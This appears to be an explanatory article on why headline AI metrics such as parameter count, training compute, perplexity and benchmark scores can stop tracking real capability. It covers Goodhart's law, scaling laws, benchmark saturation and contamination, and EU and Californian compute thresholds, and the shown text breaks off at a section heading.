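# When a headline metric of AI progress stops tracking the underlying capability

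## What a headline metric is and how it can come apart from capability

A headline metric is a single number used in the field, the press or the law as shorthand for how capable AI systems are. Model size, training compute, exam scores and the length of task a system can finish have all served as headline metrics. Each measures only part of the underlying capability, which is what a system can do across the tasks people care about. The shorthand works as long as that part changes in step with the whole. A split is the point at which changes in the metric stop matching changes in the capability.

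People who fund, buy or regulate a model want a single number because they cannot try the model on everything, and a rising line on a chart spreads more widely than a table of forty test results. In early 2026 the most widely shared chart came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit of about 30 people that tests AI models. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, described AI companies fighting to outdo one another's time horizons and investors searching the chart for signs that the boom was tapering off. The tasks behind the chart cover only programming and AI research, but people have also used it to draw conclusions about how many jobs AI could take over, which it does not measure.

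### What the number has to do

A good headline metric ranks models correctly by capability and measures the gaps between them, and it keeps doing both as methods for building models change.

Order is the least demanding of these. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.) Accuracy changed considerably on the new images, but the models kept their ranking. However, Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among models that learned from the same data, and the companies with the most capable models, known as frontier models, each train on their own data.

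Distances between scores are harder to interpret. On a test scored from 0 to 100, going from 40 to 50 removes a sixth of a model's errors, while going from 80 to 90 removes half of them, and we can't tell from the scores alone which is the bigger advance. Scores also depend on the choice of questions, so adding a hundred easy ones would raise models' scores even if the models hadn't changed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that AI papers usually plot average accuracy on a selection of items, which is not an ability.

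Psychologists have a formal condition for the last requirement, constancy across different kinds of test-taker. They call it measurement invariance. Write X for the score, ξ for the true ability and g for a group of test-takers. Invariance holds if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every ability level y and every group g,

where F is the distribution of scores. In words, two test-takers of equal ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. For AI the groups might be models from different companies, or last year's models and this year's. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody can take invariance for granted even between two language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different material.

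### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to compute this prediction from the preceding tokens. The largest models have billions and possibly trillions of parameters, according to Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

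In pretraining, developers run a large amount of text through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average penalty for poor predictions (perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale). Kearns explains that this loss falls smoothly when parameters, data and computation grow in the right proportions. This regularity made size a believable proxy for ability.

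Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward automatically. A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Developers may also wrap the model in software that lets it plan and use tools.

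Metrics can become misleading at every stage of a model's development and use. Parameter count doesn't change during post-training, so it doesn't reflect what post-training adds. Pretraining text comes largely from the public internet, where exam questions circulate with their answers, so a model may have already seen the answers to a test. Training that rewards correct answers to checkable problems may help most on the kinds of problems found in benchmarks, because benchmark designers also prefer answers they can check. A reasoning model's score depends on how long it is allowed to work, so it doesn't really have a single score.

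### Construct validity

Ability can't be observed directly, a problem psychologists have long faced in testing personality and intelligence. A good test therefore needs what they call construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break this down into steps. A benchmark designer starts with a phenomenon, picks a task to represent it, scores the task with a metric, and makes a claim based on the score. For GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A failure at any step undermines the claim. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that evaluators often confuse the metric with the thing they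 wanted to assess, and then can no longer ask whether the metric suits it.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Only about half of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

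Correlation with older benchmarks is weaker evidence for a new benchmark than it seems, although it is the usual defence. If the older benchmarks did not measure what they were meant to, agreement with them counts against the new one. Sühr and colleagues suggest that what all these benchmarks have in common could be little more than model size and quantity of training data. Kearns found some evidence for this when he applied the standard statistical model of human abilities to a large collection of benchmark results, which produced one dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model scale.

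### Goodhart's law

A valid measure can lose its validity through use. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits to Strathern (1997), is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

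*Regressional* Goodhart happens when people pick winners by an imperfect score. Suppose the score M equals true ability G plus random error. Picking the highest M favors both high ability and lucky error, so the winner's ability is on average lower than the score suggests. If error varies as much as ability does, and both follow a bell curve, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean is luck. For example, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard.

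*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric outside the range in which people saw it work. A wind gauge, for instance, can be accurate up to its design limit and read too low in a hurricane. Something similar happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as a strong signal of progress after its release in 2024. By early 2026 the best models passed about 80% of the tasks, and those that remained were unusual. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One set of tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned. Better programming skill does not help a model pass such a test, though having seen the original solution in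 training might. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers extremal Goodhart harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply and often without warning.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the metric by means that don't advance the goal, as when a teacher drills pupils in exam technique. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If the headline figure is a plain average over questions, a gain of ten percentage points in law raises it almost six times as much as the same gain in chemistry. A developer could therefore raise the score by fine-tuning a model on law, and Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to call the result a rise in general intelligence.

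*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, though that party need not be malicious. Users of Chatbot Arena want an accurate ranking, while a model's developer wants a high place in it. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release. The highest of 27 noisy scores will on average exceed a typical one, even if all the versions are equally good.

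El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm from over-optimising a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. Further optimisation is useless for the goal when extreme gaps are rare, and can damage it when they are common enough.

The online commentary *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that its "regressional" category hardly resembles Goodhart's original law. The second criticism seems right for AI metrics, because a lucky top score misleads people about one model without breaking the general link between score and ability.

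### Four routes to a split

Goodhart's law describes how a metric becomes less reliable when people optimize for it. A metric can also stop tracking capability when nobody is optimizing for it, so a list of the ways this happens has to include causes the law doesn't cover.

*Something the metric does not count starts to drive capability.* For years, developers improved models mostly by making them larger and training them on more data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, neither of which is included in a parameter count. Evidence of this problem would be two models with the same value of the metric but clearly different abilities, where the difference tracks the factor the metric omits. The cleanest test is to have a single model reason briefly and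 then at length, and check whether its performance changes while the metric stays the same.

*The benchmark saturates.* A test is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling, so that it can no longer distinguish between them. This problem starts well below 100%. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examined five benchmarks with available question-by-question results and calculated how much information each gives about models at different levels of capability. All five were least informative about the models at the top of their range. Bunched scores alone do not prove that a test is missing real differences, since the models might be equally good. Proof requires a harder test that still separates the models, or an audit showing that the remaining failures are due to flawed questions.

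*Developers optimise for the metric.* They may do so deliberately, or through contamination, where test items or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues describe a slower process that requires no bad faith, in which researchers keep the techniques that raise a popular score and drop the others, until the remaining techniques fit that particular test. One way to check for this is to test models on new questions of the same kind, and performance dropped significantly when this was done for GSM8K. Another is to train for the metric on purpose and see what else improves. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, fine-tuning models on data from the site raised scores on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, by an estimated 112% in relative terms, with limited benefit on other tasks.

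*The tested tasks stop representing the work people want done.* This can happen even when the score is accurate and the scale still has room for improvement. Exam questions were a fair sample of what people wanted from a chatbot, but became a poor one when people began to delegate jobs lasting hours. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and practical usefulness an "evaluation gap". The time horizon is open to the same objection, as METR (2026) acknowledges, because all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most months-long human tasks require collaboration. To establish that such a gap is growing, researchers must follow the same models in tests and in real work, and find that scores rise while results on the job do not.

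A metric can stop tracking capability for several reasons at once. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Frontier models' pass rate on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation, after one review judged 200 of the tasks broken and another judged 249 broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored between 66% and 73%, so the best result must include at least 56 passes on broken tasks by the first review's count, and more than 100 by the second's. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete fixes. Others required details that the instructions left out, which a model could have guessed or remembered. The pass rate alone is not enough to tell which of these explains the passes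 on broken tasks.

### Noise and narrowing

Some metrics that look broken are only noisy. The two identical copies on Chatbot Arena differed by 17 points, but each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, and more votes would have brought them closer together. When a metric has stopped tracking the capability, more data only gives a more precise value for the wrong quantity. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) measures these two problems separately. It assesses a benchmark's validity by how well results on it predict the ranking of models on a different benchmark for the same capability, and its variance by how much the score changes between successive saved copies of a model in training. High variance with good validity indicates noise, while a steady score that no longer predicts other results is more worrying.

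When models are nearly equal in ability, small measurement errors can change their ranking, which lowers the correlation between a metric and capability even if the metric hasn't changed. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a correlation of only 0.21 between a benchmark's raw accuracy and capability within a narrow band of ability. A similarly low correlation among a handful of frontier models is not enough to conclude that a metric has stopped tracking capability.

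A metric has narrowed when it still measures something, but less than people thought. Bean and colleagues reach roughly this conclusion about GSM8K. They judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, with some inflation from contamination, but much less clear as evidence of "logical reasoning", which some readers had claimed it showed. Researchers can test for narrowing by checking which other gains a higher score still predicts. If a gain on GSM8K still goes with gains on other school problems but no longer with gains on proofs or planning, the benchmark has narrowed to school mathematics. Anyone using it as a headline figure for reasoning then has a metric that no longer tracks that capability.

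## Parameter count and training compute

Until about 2023, people usually compared language models by parameter count. Developers published the number and it rose quickly. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, traces a roughly thousandfold rise from GPT-1 (117 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), and another tenfold rise to GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion.

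### Why size tracked ability

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the field a reason to care about the number. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that pretraining loss fell along a simple curve. With plenty of data, the loss was

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. The curve is smooth but very flat, and halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. Its ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, so a single number captured most of what distinguished one design from another. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, and treating it as a stand-in for ability was a further assumption.

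Size and data together determine training compute. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

C = 6ND,

where D is the number of training tokens and C is in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). For GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens, this comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

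Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of a growing compute budget to increase model size, with the best N growing as C^0.73 and the best D only as C^0.27. They favored size even though the loss in their own fits falls slightly faster with data (exponent 0.095) than with size (0.076). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so extra size partly substitutes for extra data.

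Developers followed the advice. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) listed the first five models below as the largest of their time. They built the last model in response.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
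| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

Apart from LaMDA, the older models were all trained on close to 300 billion tokens. Size was the main difference between releases, so it was reasonable to expect a bigger model to be better. That expectation depended on all developers using about the same amount of data.

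### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted their losses with a formula that includes data as well as size:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text can't be fully predicted. The second term is a penalty for having too few parameters and the third is a penalty for too little training data, and reducing one does not reduce the other.

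The constants published for the Chinchilla scaling law were slightly off. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the fit worse. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

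With these values, Gopher's penalties are 0.050 for size and 0.132 for data, and Chinchilla's are 0.081 and 0.075. Cutting the parameters to a quarter raises the predicted loss by 0.031, but training on almost five times as many tokens lowers it by 0.057, so it falls from 2.00 to 1.97 overall. For a given amount of compute, predicted loss is lowest when a times the size penalty equals b times the data penalty. Those products are 0.017 and 0.048 for Gopher, which was far too large for its data, and both are about 0.028 for Chinchilla.

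By the same condition, the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)), which is C^0.51, so parameters and tokens should grow about equally as compute increases. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have roughly tripled both.

Chinchilla, the test model, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used about the same training compute. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, against Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. It also beat MT-NLG, which had over seven times its parameters and used nearly 50% more compute, on three of the four common-sense tests with scores for both.

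Hoffmann and colleagues traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured early in training came from models whose learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than those of runs planned to end at that point, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

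The comparison has only two large runs, and Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), so data may not account for the whole gain. The general result has held up, though. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the exponent from the published chart and again got about 0.50, but with an uncertainty range more than forty times as wide as the original.

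### A small model that people preferred

In March 2022, the same month as the Chinchilla paper, OpenAI published a comparison in which the difference between models came from post-training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had 40 contractors write good answers to sample prompts and rank models' answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Each of the three stages used at most about 33,000 prompts.

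Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Raters who had supplied none of the training data showed about the same preference.

This finding concerns preference, on prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers and often asked the model to write something. It doesn't show that the small model knew more or reasoned better. The reinforcement learning lowered scores on some public tests, though mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced the drop. GPT-3 probably had much of the ability already but didn't show it on request. Users get little benefit from an ability that a model doesn't show on request, and parameter count is the same whether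 the model shows it or not.

### Two parameter counts, and smaller models

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, made it unclear which parameter count to quote. Parts of these models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model takes up, but computation depends on the active parameters, the ones used for a given token, so N in C = 6ND has to be the active count. Hoffmann and colleagues mention two early examples, the Switch Transformer with 1.7 trillion parameters and GLaM with 1.2 trillion, which needed relatively little computation for their size. DeepSeek-V3, a later model, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. It is almost four times the size of GPT-3 by total parameters and about a fifth of its size by active parameters.

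Companies also stopped publishing parameter counts. GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model without a disclosed count, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. In April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the race for parameters to the earlier race for processor clock speed, which had turned out to be a dead end.

Frontier models then got smaller. In December 2024 Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, against GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion. Part of the evidence came from open-weight models. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both scored above the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks. For closed models, Erdil used speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens,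 while the original GPT-4 cost $60 and GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second. From these figures and a calculation of serving costs, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Erdil said this could easily be off by a factor of two, since nobody outside OpenAI knows its profit margin.

Models shrank partly because developers adopted Hoffmann and colleagues' advice, but more because of demand. A developer pays for training once but pays for every token the model generates, so when millions of people use a model, it makes sense to train a smaller one for longer than the formula recommends. Developers can also distill a large model, which means training a small one to imitate it. A low cost per token matters even more when a model generates ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees.

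Erdil expected the trend to reverse, giving about 80% odds that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes, so outsiders can't properly score this forecast. Models with downloadable weights did grow again. The largest one Erdil discussed, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters. By 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 1.6 trillion in total, though it is a sparse model and uses only some of them for each token.

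### The densing law

In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed capability density, a measure of how much ability a model has per parameter. It is the model's effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same benchmark results. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they called the "densing law". If the trend held for a year, a developer could match a given model with about a twelfth of the parameters.

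In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence are suspicious of the law because the reference models were tiny and the analysis left out some obvious confounding factors. They also ask why the law counts parameters instead of compute, since density would rise if developers simply used more compute to train small models.

With the corrected constants, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that a model with about 12 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would match Gopher's predicted loss. It would use roughly twice Gopher's compute but have 23 times fewer parameters. This is only a rough guide because the numbers are far outside the range of the original experiments, but it shows that density can rise greatly without any improvement in method. Whatever the cause, parameter count is becoming less useful for judging benchmark performance unless people also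 know when and how a developer trained the model.

### What size still tracks

Parameter count still tracks how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can't work out the year a provincial museum opened the way it can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, so it has to store the year. That takes about nine bits, and earlier experiments put the capacity of language models at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

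Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this to estimate the size of closed models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, drawn mainly from the database Wikidata, from records of computer scientists and, for the easy tiers, from questions written by GPT-5. A ladder of six models of increasing size sets the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for instance, if the third model on the ladder answers it and the second does not. A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores. Li then fitted a straight line

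accuracy = α log10(N) + β

to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Reading the line backwards turns the accuracy of a closed model into an estimate of N.

In the revised version of the paper, each tenfold increase in parameters raises accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy. As a check, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size using a fit to the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The fit excludes some models that refused too many questions or that post-training had damaged. This makes it look somewhat better than it should, because closed models refuse questions too. Among sparse models, total parameters explain more of the variation in accuracy than active parameters (67% against 41%), so facts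 seem to be spread across all the experts.

Li also compared models of equal size released at different times. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a given size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month, but it rose by only 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month, and size explained only 52% of the variation. This is probably the best evidence that parameter count has narrowed to a measure of stored knowledge and no longer indicates much about reasoning.

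The first version of Li's paper, which circulated widely on Twitter, estimated that GPT-5.5, a closed model, had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found a scoring mistake. Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer and wrote that tier scores could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative score to zero. Small models guess a lot, so this floor raised their scores the most. Models under a billion parameters averaged about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it, while models over 500 billion averaged 0.57 with it and 0.51 without it. Because the floor narrowed the gap between small and large models, a slightly better score implied a much bigger model. Ten extra points meant 4.8 times as many parameters with the floor and 2.3 times as many without it.

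Benjamin and Lawrence also judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong, many because several researchers or places shared a name. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They take the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, and don't offer 1.5 trillion as the true size. Li, replying under *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, tried twelve combinations of reasonable settings, got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion for GPT-5.5, and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

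The general findings held up better than the estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that recall rises steadily with size and that it hasn't improved over time at a given size. They also accept that total parameters have an advantage over active parameters, but think the comparison exaggerates it. The remaining weakness is that the line is based on only two sizes of open model at or above a trillion parameters. Refusals also distort the results. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters, well below older Opus models, which Li attributes to frequent refusals, not to a smaller network.

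Li puts GPT-5 at about 2 trillion parameters, with an interval from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5.1, which Li puts at 634 billion, so by this method GPT-5 is about three times the size of GPT-4. That fits Erdil's forecast for OpenAI, but a factor of three is within the method's error, and the method apparently puts GPT-4 at a third of its reported size.

### Training compute as the successor

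Training compute looked like a natural replacement for parameter count because it reflects both model size and the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that ten times the compute, allocated well, lowers the loss by about 11%. For sparse models, the compute calculation uses active parameters, so it's clear which parameter count to use.

Training compute was never a complete measure of capability. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute but differed by more than seven points on MMLU, so compute tracks ability only among developers who use it equally well. Raters also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3. If both models were pretrained on the same number of tokens, the smaller one's pretraining took less than 1% of GPT-3's compute, and the post-training that led raters to prefer it needed little compute.

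OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was clearly more capable, but Epoch AI estimated that it used less training compute. OpenAI did not publish the figure for either model. Epoch attributed the drop to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which had begun to improve models more per unit of compute than further pretraining did. OpenAI had so far used little compute for this training and could scale it up quickly on a smaller base model. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute would catch up.

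Inference compute is a bigger problem for the measure because it isn't part of training. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 200-token reply. If it first generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute is the same.

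OpenAI charges more for "Pro" versions of some models, which it sells for harder reasoning work, but GPT-5 Pro is probably no larger than GPT-5. In Li's data, the two models gave the same wrong answer on 56% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from different companies almost never do this, which suggests that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro share the same weights. GPT-5 Pro also scored only 1.2 percentage points higher on factual recall. Erdil guessed in 2024 that, for most customers' budgets, models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and plenty of inference compute would beat models with 100 trillion parameters.

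Training compute is also getting harder to define. Developers increasingly use one model to generate training text for another, and a distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. Anyone reporting a model's training compute has to decide how much of the compute spent on these other models to include.

### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers began using training compute as a regulatory threshold just as these problems were appearing. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning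 and reinforcement learning. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a compute-optimal model at the EU threshold would have about 280 billion parameters and be trained on 6 trillion tokens, while one at the Californian threshold would have a little under a trillion parameters.

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. Before a training run starts, there is no model to test, but the company knows roughly how much compute the run will take. An auditor can check that figure against records of how many chips were used and for how long. A benchmark threshold would give developers a reason to score badly on purpose, whereas using less compute usually means giving up some capability. Large runs are also expensive, so the rules mostly don't affect small companies and universities.

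The argument against a fixed compute threshold is that it can end up in the wrong place. If Epoch is right that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a threshold between the two would cover the weaker model and exclude the stronger one. As methods improve, models trained with just under the threshold amount of compute become more capable every year. Growing budgets also push more models over the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Neither law's threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer, so letting a model reason for longer can make it considerably more capable without moving it over the threshold.

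These objections rule out using compute to rank frontier models. They are weaker against using it to decide which companies must test their models and report the results, because a filter only has to catch most of the models that matter. The filter still needs a way to correct errors, and both laws include one. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it based on other criteria, including benchmark results, number of users and parameter count. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which catches large companies however efficiently they train.

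The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The first review is due by January 1, 2027.

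## Perplexity and pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, whereas parameter count and training compute describe what a developer puts into the model. Developers compute the loss on validation text, which they keep out of training. Researchers long used it, usually converted to perplexity, as the standard score for a language model.

### From probabilities to perplexity

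The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the loss is the average penalty. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

perplexity = e^loss.

A tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) might split the sentence "Dogs chase cats." into four tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. If a model gives these tokens probabilities of 1/64, 1/32, 1/8 and 1/4, the penalties are 4.16, 3.47, 2.08 and 1.39, which add up to 11.09. The loss is the average penalty, 2.77, and the perplexity is 16. A model that spread its probability equally over 16 tokens, including the correct one, at every step would get the same score. A model that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1.

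Suppose a second model uses a tokenizer that splits the same sentence into eight pieces, such as "D", "ogs" and "ch". It gives the sentence the same probability as the first model did, 1 in 65,536. The total penalty is still 11.09, but the average over eight tokens is 1.39, which gives a perplexity of 4. This lower perplexity makes the second model look far better, even though both models predict the sentence equally well.

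To compare such models, researchers divide the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, write this as

bits per byte = (T × loss) / (B × ln 2),

where B is the number of bytes and ln 2 converts the result to bits. The example sentence has 16 bytes, one per character, so both models score exactly 1 bit per byte. The two models also have to be scored on the same text, because a legal disclaimer is much easier to predict than a poem.

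### Why researchers trusted it

Loss falls smoothly with scale. It is also easy to measure, because it needs no exam questions or graders, and precise, because every token of validation text contributes to it. These advantages would not matter to anyone outside the field if models did not become more capable as loss fell.

There is a partial reason to expect ability to follow pretraining loss. The probability that a model produces the right answer to a question is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the total penalty on the answer's tokens. But as Du, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), ℓ is different from the pretraining loss, which is an average over all the tokens in the training data. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation. A model that learned to calculate, and so cut its penalty on those tokens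 from 3 to 0.1, would lower its average loss by only about 0.003. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether ability follows the average.

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They kept the data, tokenizer and architecture the same, saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 sets of tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension, exams and mathematical word problems. When they plotted scores against loss, all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one trained briefly if their losses were equal. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, the rank correlation between score and loss was −0.996. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens,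 largely followed the same curves.

On four of the 12 tests, however, models stayed at the level of random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of 9, and scores rose after that. The four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of them. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, so Du and colleagues also tracked the probability that models gave to the right choice on MMLU and C-Eval, and found the same threshold. Someone who had only seen models with a loss above 2.2 would have watched the loss improve while the MMLU score stayed flat, and could not have predicted the rise from the scores.

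### The same loss on different data

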